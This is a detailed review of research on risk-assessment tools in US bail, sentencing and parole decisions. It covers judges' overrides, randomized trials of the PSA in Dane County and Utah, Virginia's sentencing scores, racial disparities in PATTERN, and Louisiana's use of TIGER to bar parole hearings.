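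The statistical model behind the risk bands was mediocre. Its AUC of 0.69 was within the range that Desmarais and colleagues found for pretrial tools already in use. Some judges departed so far from a sensible ranking of defendants by risk that even this model was enough to reveal it.

These findings do not justify replacing the judges. Rambachan scored each way of deciding by how many people it jailed and how many released defendants missed court, assuming the worst result consistent with the data. For judges who failed the test, using a formula in only the lowest-risk and highest-risk cases never did worse than the judges and improved the score by up to 20%. Using it in every case could lower the score by up to 25%, depending on how harmful one considers unnecessary detention. The reason may be that judges learn useful things in court about medium-risk defendants, whose records alone provide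 little information.

The test still requires a researcher to decide which facts may influence a judge's aims. Rambachan proved that if every recorded fact may influence them, no pattern of decisions can count as a mistake. For instance, a judge who believed that jail was especially harmful to people with addictions might deliberately release some who were likely to miss court, and the New York test would count those releases as prediction errors. Unrecorded family circumstances could produce the same false result. The data also predate New York's 2019 bail reform, which changed when judges can set bail.

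### When judges override a tool they already have

The New York studies compare judges with a hypothetical formula, but *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) examines a large mid-Atlantic city whose judges already received a risk score and a recommendation to release or detain. The study period was October 2016 to March 2020, according to *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions*, a 2024 summary by the National Bureau of Economic Research. Judges overrode 12% of the recommendations to release and 54% of the recommendations to detain.

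A judge may override the tool because they disagree about a defendant's risk, or because they are willing to release more people than the tool's designers were. To separate these reasons, Angelova and colleagues compared each judge with the tool at the judge's own release rate. If a judge released 80% of defendants, they compared the results with what would have happened if the city had released the 80% with the lowest scores. A judge who was only more lenient than the designers would match the tool, while one who was better at spotting risk would see less misconduct (missed court dates and new arrests) among the defendants they released.

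Some of the people with the lowest scores had been jailed, so the researchers again had to estimate how those people would have behaved if released. They measured how misconduct changed from stricter to more lenient judges and extended the trend. For example, if misconduct in a low-scoring group is 10% under judges who release 80% of the group and 12% under judges who release 90%, a straight line gives 14% for releasing everyone. This requires a stronger assumption than Rambachan's ceiling does, because the trend might not be straight. The results were similar when the researchers used curved trends, and when they extended the trend only as far as the most lenient judge and used bounds for everyone else.

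Misconduct was 2.4 percentage points (about 15%) higher under the judges than under the tool. In the 2023 working paper, 90% of judges did worse than the tool when they overrode it, and 10% did better. Nearly 70% would have had less misconduct if they had chosen whom to override by flipping a coin. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, the 2025 journal version, with a sample of 62 judges, also found a subset who beat the tool. If that subset is still 10%, it contains only about six judges, too few to describe with much confidence.

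Other aims could also explain why some judges did worse, but a trade-off between accuracy and racial fairness probably does not. In an earlier draft, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2022) found that the less accurate judges widened the gap in release rates between white and non-white defendants who posed the same risk, while the more accurate judges generally narrowed it. The pattern also held within groups defined by age, education and the seriousness of the charge.

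### What the better judges did differently

The two groups of judges had similar politics, demographics and years of experience, though the better judges were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement. Both groups overrode the tool about equally often, and for defendants who looked similar on paper. The difference seems to come from how they used information the tool did not have.

Angelova and colleagues tested this by modeling each group's decisions from the recorded facts alone, much as Kleinberg and colleagues had done in New York. The better judges outperformed the model of their own decisions, so whatever they considered beyond the recorded facts was useful. The other judges did worse than their model, so they would have done better by weighing the recorded facts in their usual way and ignoring everything else.

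Several of the weaker judges' errors are specific enough for a court to act on. These judges were more likely to jail people with an out-of-state address, though such an address predicted little. They also overreacted to unrelated cases. After they heard the case of someone arrested for a serious violent felony while on pretrial release, their release rate for other defendants fell by as much as 12 percentage points, with no detectable reduction in misconduct. The better judges barely reacted to such cases. In a survey, the weaker judges put more weight on demographic factors, including race, when deciding whether to require money bail, while the better judges put more weight on mental health, drug use and ability to pay.

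The better judges set money bail less often and required treatment or counselling more often. If treatment prevents some missed court dates, part of their advantage comes from changing what defendants did rather than from better forecasting. A court could copy their use of treatment without improving anyone's predictions.

The right general policy on overrides is less clear. Banning them would improve most judges' results but worsen those of the few whose overrides do better than the tool. A court could not identify those few by their experience or politics, and measuring each judge's record requires thousands of cases assigned almost at random.

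### Whether judges already follow formulas

If a judge's habits can be written down, others can examine them as they would a risk score. In *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?*, Manchanda, Chen and colleagues (2026) tried to write down the habits of 21 magistrates in Harris County, Texas, which includes Houston. They used 22,361 cases from 2020 to 2025, mostly more serious misdemeanours. In each case, a magistrate held a hearing and decided whether to release the person on a personal bond or require a secured bond, which usually means paying to get out. The magistrates granted personal bonds in 17.5% of the cases.

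For each magistrate, the researchers collected every small decision tree that reproduced the magistrate's decisions about as well as the best one. In about 18% of the cases, all of the magistrate's trees predicted the wrong decision. The researchers set those cases aside and fitted a new tree to the rest, using at most five questions to reach any answer. For 17 of the 21 magistrates, the new tree matched at least 85% of the remaining decisions. The questions covered factors such as age, pending cases and earlier bond revocations.

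The 85% figure excludes cases that small trees could not explain, so it overstates how well such trees match the magistrates' decisions overall. Before the researchers removed those cases, the best tree for each magistrate matched between 61% and 99% of decisions, and only four of the 21 reached 85%. The researchers fitted the two sets of trees differently, so removing cases may not account for the whole change. The study has no data on defendants' behaviour after release, so it cannot test whether any magistrate's rule predicts that behaviour.

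Manchanda and colleagues read the records of 100 of the cases that the trees got wrong and found an explanation for every one. Some had mistakes on the form, such as ticks for two kinds of bond. In others, the magistrate knew about charges or custody outside the county. The rest depended on details that the database did not include. For example, the magistrate granted a personal bond in one family assault case but refused it in another of the same legal class because the violence was worse.

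The researchers classify all of this as noise in the data, which is reasonable if the aim is to find each magistrate's usual rule. But a good judge can use information such as the severity of an assault, which a risk score cannot. The judges who beat the tool in the mid-Atlantic city seem to have used this kind of information. If a county replaced its magistrates with formulas based on their usual rules, it would get rid of the form errors but also lose this information.

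The magistrates' rules also differed a great deal. Age mattered for all 21, but the models for one pair predicted opposite decisions in 94% of the cases with defendants aged 24 or younger. This supports Rambachan's decision not to assume that all judges have the same priorities. In matched pairs of similar cases, a single magistrate made the same decision about 76% of the time, while two different magistrates agreed only about 55% of the time. The 55% figure is hard to interpret, because two magistrates who each refused a personal bond to a random 82.5% of defendants would agree 71% of the time. The lower figure probably reflects either very different refusal rates or a sample that the researchers had balanced between the two outcomes.

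## What changed when judges were given scores, 2011 to 2026

Judges keep the final decision, so the effects of risk scores "depend crucially on how judges use" the tools, as Stevenson and Doleac (2018) wrote of reforms in Kentucky and Virginia. Some researchers have compared decisions before and after a court adopted a tool, and others have withheld the score in randomly chosen cases. In most places, judges moved modestly towards the tools' recommendations. The strongest studies have not found a fall in new arrests or missed court dates.

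### How a recommendation changed bail in Kentucky

In Kentucky a pretrial officer scores each defendant after an arrest and phones a judge, who usually decides on bail within minutes. In 2011 the officers used a checklist of up to 24 points. They told the judge only the risk level, which was low for 0 to 5 points, moderate for 6 to 13 and high for 14 or more. From 8 June that year, a new state law recommended release without money bail for everyone at low or moderate risk. A judge could override the recommendation by giving a reason as short as "flight risk".

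Megan Stevenson's *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018) examined the law using records of more than a million cases. Judges required money bail much less often, but the share of defendants released from jail rose only slightly, perhaps because many of those spared bail would have paid it. Both changes faded as judges returned to their old habits. Missed court dates and new arrests also increased.

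Albright (2024), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, separated the effect of the recommendation from the effect of the score. The study covers about 131,000 bail decisions from March 2011 to June 2013, when the checklist stayed the same. High-risk defendants had no recommendation before or after the law, so changes in their release rate reflect other factors. For example, if release without money bail rose by 17 percentage points for low- and moderate-risk defendants and by 3 points for high-risk ones, the estimated effect of the recommendation would be the difference, 14 points.

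Albright's actual estimates were between 10 and 15 points, an increase of about half. Albright also compared people who scored just under and just over 14, before and after the law, and found a similar relative increase.

Judges already knew each defendant's risk level, so the recommendation told them nothing new about the defendant. Albright suggests that it protected them from blame. In a simplified version of Albright's model, a judge requires money bail if

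P(jail) × cost of jail < P(misconduct) × blame for misconduct

Here P(jail) is the chance that a defendant who must pay stays in jail, and P(misconduct) is the chance that a released defendant misses court or has a new arrest. Suppose these chances are 50% and 20%, and the judge gives jail a weight of 10 and blame a weight of 40. The judge compares 5 (50% of 10) with 8 (20% of 40) and requires money. If the legislature has recommended release and takes half the blame, the 8 falls to 4 and the judge releases the defendant without requiring money.

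The results fit this explanation but do not prove it. Judges may instead have taken the law as an instruction about how lenient to be, or found it easier not to give a reason. The data also cover less than three months before the law, a short time for checking whether the two groups were following the same trend.

About 90% of defendants scored below 14, but judges had released only 32% without money bail before the law. A cut-off of 4 would have matched that rate. The legislature was using the tool to ask for much more leniency. Judges did become more lenient, but by less than the legislature asked.

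Black defendants benefited less from the recommendation than white defendants with the same score. Albright found that this was mainly because judges who saw more black defendants were less likely to follow the recommendation. A uniform rule therefore widened a racial gap, even though each judge may have treated black and white defendants the same.

### Virginia's scores at sentencing

Virginia began scoring people convicted of non-violent felonies (drug offences, larceny and fraud) in the early 2000s. If someone scored below a cut-off, the sentencing guidelines recommended an alternative to jail or prison, such as probation. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2024) found that judges changed their sentences in response to the scores, but incarceration did not fall and public safety did not detectably improve.

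To test whether judges paid attention to the score, Stevenson and Doleac compared people just below the cut-off with people just above it, who were nearly identical except for the recommendation. In an earlier version of the paper, Stevenson and Doleac (2019) reported that people just below the cut-off were 6 percentage points less likely to go to jail or prison, and that their sentences were about 23% shorter. The journal version's *Online Appendix* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2023) gives a consistent result. Sentences just above the cut-off were 1.75 months longer, against an average of nearly 11 months. The estimate is imprecise, with a 95% range from about five days to more than three months.

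This comparison shows that the recommendation affected people near the line, but it cannot show whether Virginia locked up fewer people overall. To test that, Stevenson and Doleac used a sample of about 64,700 cases to compare people whose offences made them eligible for scoring with other people convicted of felonies, before and after the tool was introduced. These are the appendix's estimates of the tool's net effect on eligible defendants, with ranges calculated from its standard errors.

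| Outcome | Estimated change | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Went to jail or prison | +1.0 points | −0.7 to +2.7 |
| Length of sentence | +4% | 0% to +9% |
| New felony conviction within three years of sentencing | +0.8 points | −0.3 to +1.9 |

Judges gave shorter sentences to people with low scores and longer ones to people with high scores, and the two changes roughly cancelled out. In theory this should still have reduced crime, because the people in prison were now riskier, but the researchers detected no reduction. Another measure in the appendix, felony convictions within three years of *release*, rose by 1.6 points. This is weak evidence of harm, because the researchers tried many measures and found no clear change in new felony charges over the same period.

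Part of the explanation is that judges also aimed to be lenient to young defendants, although youth is one of the strongest predictors of reoffending. Among people with the same score and the same recommended sentence, those under 23 received sentences about 23% shorter. The tool still raised young defendants' chance of incarceration by 4 percentage points and lengthened their sentences by 12% relative to older defendants. The 2019 version of the paper estimates that these increases would have been 15 points and 53% if judges had followed every recommendation.

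The tool was also a weak predictor, with an AUC of 0.58. A random forest that Stevenson and Doleac built with many more facts reached only 0.59. They suspect that the people the tool scored were too alike, since a tool can easily distinguish a 70-year-old from a 19-year-old but not one young shoplifter from another.

Prison itself might have been making people more likely to reoffend, which could have cancelled any benefit from locking up riskier people. The cut-off made it possible to test this, because people just above it were more likely to go to prison than people just below it, for reasons unrelated to their behaviour. Prison reduced reoffending for up to seven years after sentencing, so this was not the explanation.

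The statewide comparison showed no clear effect on racial disparities in sentencing. Black defendants' sentences rose by an estimated 4% or so relative to white defendants', but the 95% range runs from a fall of 5% to a rise of 14%. Virginia's judges were already sentencing black defendants more harshly before they had scores, and afterwards black defendants still received sentences 12% to 15% longer than similar white defendants with the same score and recommended sentence. The racial gap grew in the courts that seemed to respond most to the tool. Black defendants had higher scores on average, and judges in those courts were more willing to overlook a high score when the defendant was white.

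Stevenson and Doleac conclude that strict adherence to the risk scores would have reduced incarceration but led to harsher treatment of young people. The effect on incarceration depends on how adherence is defined. If every low-risk person had gone free, incarceration would have fallen by 19 percentage points. If low-risk people facing prison had received a year in jail instead, it would have fallen by 7. A third version also changed the sentences of high-risk people to the average that judges gave others with similar scores, and in that version incarceration rose by 5.

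Tulane University's *AI sentencing cut jail time for low-risk offenders* describes another study of more than 50,000 Virginia convictions. Low-risk offenders with a recommendation for an alternative punishment were more likely to avoid incarceration, by 16% for drug crimes, 11% for fraud and 6% for larceny. These results cover only people who got the recommendation, so they are compatible with a net effect of zero if judges were harsher on everyone else. This study too found that racial bias persisted.

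Virginia also introduced a separate score for sex offenders, which could only raise the recommended maximum sentence, yet sentences fell. Judges told Stevenson and Doleac that releasing someone who reoffends can hurt a judge's career more than jailing someone needlessly. A low score may have protected them from blame for being lenient. This is close to Albright's explanation for Kentucky, although in Virginia the tool had the opposite effect to the one its designers intended.

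### When a score arrives with other reforms

Before-and-after comparisons are harder to interpret when a court changes several things at once. New Jersey began using the PSA in January 2017 as part of a law that nearly ended money bail, let judges hold some defendants without bail, set deadlines for trials and created a supervision service. The number of people in jail awaiting trial fell sharply, but the fall had begun before the law took effect. The research organisation MDRC evaluated the changes in 2019 and could not separate the score's effect from those of the other changes.

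MDRC also studied Mecklenburg County, North Carolina, which adopted the PSA in 2014. Judges set money bail less often afterwards, without a detectable rise in missed court dates or new charges. The county had already been using another risk tool, so the study compared the PSA and its accompanying policies with that earlier tool. Both evaluations suggest that a place can release more people without a large increase in crime, but neither shows that it needs a risk score to do so.

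Jodi Viljoen and colleagues' 2019 review combined 22 studies of how risk tools affect detention and release. On average, adopting a tool was associated with slightly fewer people in custody and slightly less reoffending. When the reviewers removed the studies with a high risk of bias, neither result was statistically significant. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi judged the effects to be modest at most, drawing heavily on a 2024 systematic review by Lawson and colleagues.

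### The Dane County trial

Dane County, Wisconsin, agreed to an experiment before it adopted the PSA. *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Danser, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) describes the design. From mid-2017 to the end of 2019, researchers randomly selected half of the county's first-appearance hearings. The court commissioner (the official who decides on bail) and the lawyers on both sides received the PSA scores and the recommendation from the county's decision-making framework only in those hearings. The commissioner chose between cash bail and a signature bond, which lets someone leave without paying. The researchers followed the cases for two years.

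Because chance alone determined who had a score, the two groups should have been alike in every other way. Random assignment avoids the main weakness of the Kentucky and Virginia studies, which depended on the assumption that their comparison groups would have followed the same trend.

The commissioners did respond to the scores. The effect was clear among people who scored 5 out of 6 for a new arrest.

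| Decision | With the PSA | Without the PSA |
|---|---|---|
| Signature bond | 45% | 58% |
| Cash bail of $500 or less | 30% | 19% |
| Higher cash bail | 25% | 23% |

People with low scores got signature bonds more often. But 28% of people had a new arrest or similar charge with the PSA and 27% without it, a difference that chance could easily produce. There was also no significant change in violent offences, missed court dates, days in jail before the case ended or measures of racial fairness.

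One of the two explanations that Danser and colleagues offer as their best guesses is that the PSA predicted badly in Dane County. People who scored high for risk of missing court missed it only a little more often than people who scored low. This evidence comes only from people who spent at least a day out of jail, so it has the usual selective labels problem.

The other explanation is that bail itself made little difference. Danser and colleagues estimate that only about 5% of defendants would get into trouble on a signature bond but not on cash bail, and that the rest would behave the same way on either. If so, even a perfect score would have helped little, because the decision it was meant to improve hardly affected what defendants did.

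A county with this problem might benefit more from text message reminders than from a better score. But the 5% figure depends on a statistical model, and Danser and colleagues plan to check it against trials elsewhere.

### A judge, the PSA and a language model

Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, used interim data from the same trial, covering 1,891 first arrests, to address the harder question of whether judges' decisions were correct. They count a decision as correct if it imposes cash bail on someone who would otherwise get into trouble, or a signature bond on someone who would not. They present the results as an illustration of their method. The paper appeared in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2025.

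Random assignment avoids the selective labels problem, at least for comparing decisions with and without the PSA. Suppose 700 of every 1,000 defendants would stay out of trouble on a signature bond. The researchers don't know this number, but it must be about the same in both groups.

| | Without the PSA | With the PSA |
|---|---|---|
| Would stay out of trouble (unknown) | 700 | 700 |
| Got a signature bond and stayed out of trouble (observed) | 550 | 540 |
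| Got cash bail needlessly | 150 | 160 |

The difference in needless cash bail is 10 whether the unknown number is 650 or 750, because that number cancels out. It also cancels out of the difference in how many people got a signature bond and then got into trouble.

With real data, the PSA made no significant difference to the share of wrong decisions. The judge departed from the PSA's recommendation in 30% of cases when not given it, and in about 25% when given it. The judge was no harsher with the PSA, imposing cash bail on around 25% of people in both groups.

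No court had let the PSA decide on its own, so Ben-Michael and colleagues calculated upper and lower limits on how it would have done. Following its recommendations would have led to more needless cash bail than the judge imposed. Which system someone prefers depends on how bad they think needless cash bail is compared with giving a signature bond to someone who then misses court or is arrested for a violent crime. For missed court dates, the judge was clearly better if needless cash bail is at least 1.63 times as bad as the other mistake. For violent arrests, the judge was better even if it is only about a third as bad. The PSA was not clearly better at any ratio the researchers tried, from 1/100 to 100.

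This seems to conflict with the finding that most judges in a mid-Atlantic city did worse than their tool, but Angelova and colleagues compared each judge with the tool at the same release rate. In Dane County, the framework recommended cash bail for about 36% of people, while the judge imposed it on about 25%. A stricter rule will usually produce more needless bail even if it ranks people well. Part of the PSA's poor result may therefore come from the county's cutoffs for recommending bail, which can be changed without changing the score.

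Ben-Michael and colleagues also tested Llama 3, an open language model that Meta released in April 2024. They told it to act as a judge in Dane County, gave it the same facts that go into the PSA and asked for a decision. It was harsher than the real judge, imposed more needless cash bail and made more mistakes overall. They described the risks to consider in the prompt but did not specify how much weight to give each kind of mistake. Much more capable models have since replaced Llama 3, so the result is weak evidence of how current ones would do, though even a far better model would have only the PSA's short list of facts to work with.

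The researchers then examined when a judge should see the PSA at all. Their best rule would show it only for defendants with fairly high scores for missing court and for new arrests who also have a flag for violence. Compared with never showing it, this would reduce the share of wrong decisions by about one percentage point.

### Paper decisions in Utah

The Utah trial was larger, and its judges responded more clearly. Imai and colleagues analysed 9,855 first arrests in the four counties where judges decided on paper. The researchers randomised by defendant, so someone in the PSA group for one arrest stayed in it for the next.

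Utah's judges were much stricter than the PSA. In cases that qualified for a recommendation of release without bail, judges who had not seen the recommendation imposed cash bail about 80% of the time, compared with 72% for judges who had seen it. Overall, the share of people released without bail rose from about 18% to nearly 24%, too large a change to be due to chance.

New arrests within two years hardly changed, at about 16% without the PSA and 17% with it, a difference that could be due to chance. These totals are added up from the paper's separate figures for each combination of decision and recommendation. In Utah, then, the PSA led to more releases without bail, with no clear increase in crime. In Dane County, it led to more cash bail for some people and less for others. The same nine factors can shift judges' decisions in different directions, depending on how strict the judges already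 are and what the local framework recommends.

Whether the change in Utah was an improvement depends on how much harm cash bail does. Imai and colleagues repeated their evaluation with many different weights. Decisions made with the PSA come out better if cash bail is very harmful, since they involve less of it, but the advantage disappears if cash bail does little harm. A county that wants to know whether the PSA worked therefore has to decide how many needless bail payments it would accept to prevent one new arrest.

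### The proposed triage score

Imai and colleagues propose a "triage score" that would estimate how someone would behave both on cash bail and on release, and so divide defendants into four types.

| Type (the researchers' names) | If released without bail | If given cash bail |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | No new arrest | No new arrest |
| Preventable | New arrest | No new arrest |
| Backlash | No new arrest | New arrest |
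| Hopeless | New arrest | New arrest |

Two hypothetical defendants have the same risk score because each has a 40% chance of a new arrest if released. The first has a 30% chance of being "preventable" and a 10% chance of being "hopeless", while the second has a 40% chance of being "hopeless". In this example, a new arrest counts as 1 unit of harm and cash bail as 0.2.

| | Expected harm if released | Expected harm with cash bail |
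|---|---|---|
| First defendant | 0.4 | 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.3 |
| Second defendant | 0.4 | 0.2 + 0.4 = 0.6 |

The judge should require bail from the first defendant and release the second. A judge using only the risk score would treat them alike. If bail caused 0.35 units of harm instead of 0.2, the judge should release both.

The framework can also include regret, an extra penalty for imposing bail on someone who would have been fine without it. This makes the moral judgement more explicit, but it makes a difference only when a judge has more than two options, such as release, low bail, high bail and detention. With only two options, as in the Utah analysis, ordinary penalties can represent the same preferences, according to the paper.

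No one has built a triage score for a court. It would be harder to validate than a risk score, because nobody can see how the same person behaves both with and without bail. The Utah analysis estimates average effects by comparing similar people who got different decisions. This works only if the data include everything that affects both the decision and the outcome. That assumption is more believable in Utah than in most places, because the researchers had the same files as the judges, including the police statements, which they converted to numbers with a language model. The assumption would be harder to defend in courts that hold live hearings.

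Someone would also have to set the weights, and Imai and colleagues think officials should do this according to their own values. A legislature might do it openly, but if a software company did it, a defendant could face a new version of the problem Eric Loomis had with COMPAS. He could see the facts but not how much they counted.

### How much the null results rule out

A result that is not statistically significant can mean that a tool has no effect or that the study was too small to find one. The width of the 95% range helps tell these apart.

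| Study | Outcome | Estimated change | Rough 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virginia | New felony conviction within three years | +0.8 points | −0.3 to +1.9 |
| Dane County | New arrest or similar charge | +1 point | −2 to +4 |
| Utah | The same, within two years | +0.8 points | −0.6 to +2.3 |

The last two ranges are calculated from the published percentages and the approximate number of cases. Ben-Michael and colleagues describe their sample as around 40% of the Dane County trial, which implies about 4,700 cases in the full trial.

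All three studies rule out large benefits. If the PSA had cut new arrests in Dane County by a quarter, to about 20%, the trial would almost certainly have detected it. Virginia's results are the most precise, and Stevenson (2024) wrote that they "can reject even small declines in recidivism".

But only small declines in new convictions should have been expected. For example, a score might lead Virginia's judges to imprison three high-risk people in every 100 instead of three low-risk ones. If the high-risk people each have a 25% chance of a new conviction and the low-risk people a 10% chance, and prison prevents all of those convictions, the overall rate falls by 0.45 percentage points. The Virginia study could barely rule out a decline of that size, and could not rule out one half as large.

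The Dane County trial had much less chance of detecting a realistic effect. If the PSA had led judges to put an extra 5% of defendants on cash bail, and bail had deterred 5% of those defendants, new arrests would have fallen by a quarter of a percentage point. An experiment would need about a million hearings to have a good chance of detecting that. The trial is therefore good evidence that the PSA did not greatly change the county's results, but it cannot distinguish a tiny benefit from no effect or a tiny harm.

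The trials may also have underestimated the PSA's effect on decisions, because the same officials saw it in some cases and not in others. If they learned from the reports which facts lead to a high score, they could have applied that knowledge when they had no report, making decisions in the two groups more alike. An experiment that gave the PSA to some courts and withheld it from others would avoid this problem, but it would need many courts.

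Finding no increase in crime can also be good news if judges release more people and the county's aim is to stop jailing those who cannot pay bail. Utah's results look something like this, although the range still allows a two-percentage-point increase in new arrests, and some people whom judges released without bail would have stayed in jail for other reasons. In Dane County, neither crime nor jail time fell.

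### Do judges rely on the scores too much or too little?

In the places researchers have studied, judges have more often ignored risk tools than deferred to them, despite a common fear that they would defer to a number because it looks scientific. Fewer than half of the people Virginia's tool recommended for diversion got it, and judges seemed to use the scores less over time. In Pennsylvania, which introduced a sentencing tool in 2020, *Ghosting the Machine* (2023) found that judges overwhelmingly disregarded it.

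Riley (2024), in *Overriding (In)justice*, found that the pretrial officers who calculate scores also override recommendations, for personal, professional and organisational reasons. A recommendation may therefore already include an officer's judgement when it reaches the judge. An evaluation based only on judges' overrides would leave this out.

How often judges agree with a tool is a poor measure of whether they rely on it too much. Kentucky's judges followed the recommendation in only some cases, yet the recommendation changed many decisions without giving them new information about any defendant. *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (2025) describes how bureaucratic, legal and political pressures shape judges' use of scores. A judge under political pressure might follow a recommendation for release because it offers protection, or reject it because the protection isn't enough.

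The Dane County data gave no sign that the PSA helped the judge follow it when it was right and override it when it was wrong. Ben-Michael and colleagues looked separately at cases where the PSA recommended cash bail and cases where it did not, and found that showing the judge the recommendation did not clearly improve decisions in either group.

Laboratory experiments suggest why this is difficult. In one set, ordinary people made predictions with help from a risk assessment, which researchers presented in different ways. Some presentations improved the predictions. But in every version, participants could not judge the tool's accuracy or their own, and they did not rely on the tool more when it performed better. They also used it in biased ways. Judges have more experience, but they may get too little feedback to learn when to trust the score.

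## Government tools and what audits of them found, 2018 to 2026

Judges in Kentucky and Virginia could ignore the recommendations they received. Prison, parole and probation agencies also use risk scores, and some of these are binding, meaning that a rule attaches a consequence to the score whether or not anyone agrees with it. Others are advisory, so an official still has to decide and may depart from the score. The five public tools below include both kinds, and officials, auditors or reporters have examined each of them.

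### PATTERN and early release from US federal prisons

The First Step Act of 2018 required the Federal Bureau of Prisons to adopt a risk assessment system, and the Department of Justice to review it every year and publish the results. The system, PATTERN, estimates whether a prisoner will be arrested again or return to federal custody within three years of release. Men and women each have their own two scales, one for any reoffending and one for violence. Age and criminal history count heavily, but so does conduct in prison, such as disciplinary reports and completed programmes.

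The rating affects how quickly a prisoner earns time off, under a rule described in the National Institute of Justice's *2023 Review and Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment Tool* (2024). Eligible prisoners earn 10 days of credit for every 30 days of approved programmes. Those rated minimum or low risk on both scales earn another five if their risk has not risen over two consecutive assessments. Over 720 days of programmes, they earn 360 days of credit instead of 240. The Act also generally requires a minimum or low rating, or a warden's approval, before a prisoner can use the credits. On the men's general scale, 39 points is low risk and 40 is medium, so a one-point difference can change a prisoner's time off by months.

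The first version contained mistakes. The department published it as version 1.2 in January 2020, and the bureau began scoring everyone in its custody. A year later, a review of the underlying data and code reported discrepancies in how the developers had defined, coded and scored some items. The bureau corrected the typing errors on its forms but kept rating prisoners with the old weights for about 15 months, although the department knew those weights came from faulty data. During that time, the department consulted experts and sought the attorney general's approval for a plan to refit the weights. Version 1.3, with weights fitted to the corrected data, came into use in April 2022.

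The 2024 review tested version 1.3 on 40,293 people who left federal prison in the year to September 2019. The AUCs for three-year outcomes, based on each person's last assessment, ranged from 0.745 to 0.776, better than those of most tools in the earlier reviews. Among men, 10% of those rated minimum risk were rearrested or returned to custody within three years, compared with 31% at low risk, 59% at medium and 78% at high.

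Prisoners can also change their ratings. The share of men in the two lower categories on both scales rose from 40% at the first assessment to 50% at the last. Ageing accounted for only about a third of the average fall in men's general scores. Among men who started with the same score, those whose scores fell further reoffended less. That is useful for prediction, but it doesn't show that the programmes caused the improvement, since the men who complete them may already have been changing.

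Everyone in this sample left prison before the bureau started using PATTERN. The reviewers calculated the scores afterwards from old records, so the review tests the formula as written, not the ratings that staff now produce. The two already differ on one item, because the bureau counts people on the waiting list for a high school equivalency course as taking part and the validated formula does not.

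The findings on race are less favourable. These results are for men on the general scale, where "higher risk" means a medium or high rating.

| | White | Black | Hispanic | Native American | Asian |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rated higher risk | 38% | 59% | 39% | 65% | 26% |
| New arrest or return within three years | 43% | 50% | 42% | 72% | 28% |
| False positive rate | 19% | 41% | 23% | 41% | 12% |
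| False negative rate | 37% | 23% | 39% | 25% | 37% |
| Positive predictive value | 72% | 66% | 66% | 83% | 67% |
| Chance of reoffending compared with white men who had the same score (percentage points) | – | −6.6 | −4.3 | +12.5 | −9.3 |

In Broward County, COMPAS failed ProPublica's test of fairness but roughly passed Northpointe's. PATTERN's general scale performs worse for Black men than for white men on both tests. Their false positive rate is twice as high, and their higher-risk ratings are less likely to be correct. The scale underestimates the risk of Native American men relative to white men. Among men rated minimum or low risk, 53% of Native Americans reoffended, compared with 26% of white men. Among women with the same score, Black women were 7.9 percentage points less likely than white women to reoffend, and Native American women were 11.1 percentage points more likely.

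The results on the men's violence scale look more like Broward's. The false positive rate was 47% for Black men and 29% for white men, but Black men were 4.9 points *more* likely than white men with the same score to have a new violent arrest. Lowering Black men's scores on both scales would therefore correct one and make the other less accurate.

The attorney general moved the cut-offs on the general scales in April 2022, which reduced the racial difference in ratings. But a new cut-off cannot change the gap between people with the same score, and for Black men and women that gap was wider in the 2024 review than in the previous one. In September 2023 the bureau began working with the University of California, Berkeley, on a way to measure new convictions instead of new arrests. This might help if police arrest Black people more readily on weak evidence. The completion date for the conviction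 data was unknown when the 2024 review came out.

The institute hired two outside consultants, Rhys Hester and Ryan Labrecque, for these reviews, including the previous one. They also co-wrote *Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment* (Labrecque, Hester and Gwinn, 2023), which the department's library lists as the tool's first external validation. They have reported unwelcome results about race year after year, so there is little sign that they are protecting the tool. Still, a different team working from the raw data would be a stronger check, especially given the mistakes in the first version.

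### Louisiana makes a score decide who gets a parole hearing

A federal prisoner rated medium risk on PATTERN loses credits but can work to lower the rating. In Louisiana, a moderate rating on a tool called TIGER now makes a prisoner ineligible for parole, and he can do almost nothing to change it.

Louisiana State University and the state corrections department built TIGER (Targeted Interventions to Greater Enhance Re-entry) with a $1.75 million federal grant, as part of a 2014 effort to reduce prison populations. Keith Nordyke, one of its creators, told ProPublica and Verite News that prisons were supposed to give the highest-risk people the most counselling and job training. The parole board began looking at the scores in 2018. An LSU article describes a man who left Angola prison after 44 years, in part because TIGER had rated him low in risk and needs.

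In March 2024 Louisiana Governor Jeff Landry signed a law, effective that August, that allows only prisoners rated low risk to go before the parole board. A separate law abolished parole for nearly everyone who committed a crime after 1 August, so the risk score mainly affects people who were already in prison. About 13,000 people, nearly half the state's prisoners, were rated moderate or high risk, though some of them were ineligible for parole anyway. Seven criminal justice experts told ProPublica that no other state uses risk scores to automatically exclude large parts of its prison population from parole.

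The cases of two men with similar criminal histories and the same moderate rating show what changed. Alonzo Allen was serving 40 years for drug and gun offences when he appeared before the board in 2021. A member asked him whether the instrument might be wrong about him, and his warden praised his work on his addictions. The board voted unanimously to release him. Nearly four years later he was driving a truck and had not broken the terms of his parole.

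Calvin Alexander, who is 70, nearly blind and uses a wheelchair, had a hearing scheduled for September 2024. He had taken anger management classes, learned a trade and kept a clean disciplinary record. Two months before the hearing, officials wrote to tell him that his rating made him ineligible. He had broken a curfew and drunk alcohol while on parole for a 1994 conviction, and past parole violations weigh heavily in the score.

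Most of TIGER's other inputs are also fixed, including age at first arrest, work history before prison and past marijuana convictions, and none of them reflects what a person has done in prison. Relying on fixed inputs is less of a problem if the score only decides who gets counselling first, since a treatment tool is meant to identify people with difficult histories. It is harder to defend in a parole decision, which is partly about whether someone has changed. The economist Megan Stevenson, who studied Kentucky and Virginia, also objected that the employment question makes poorer people less eligible for parole.

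A binding score also decides each person's case by their group's estimated risk. Suppose 40 out of every 100 people with a moderate rating would reoffend. If the score were advisory, the board would know to be careful with all 100. The Louisiana rule denies all 100 a hearing, including the 60 who would not reoffend.

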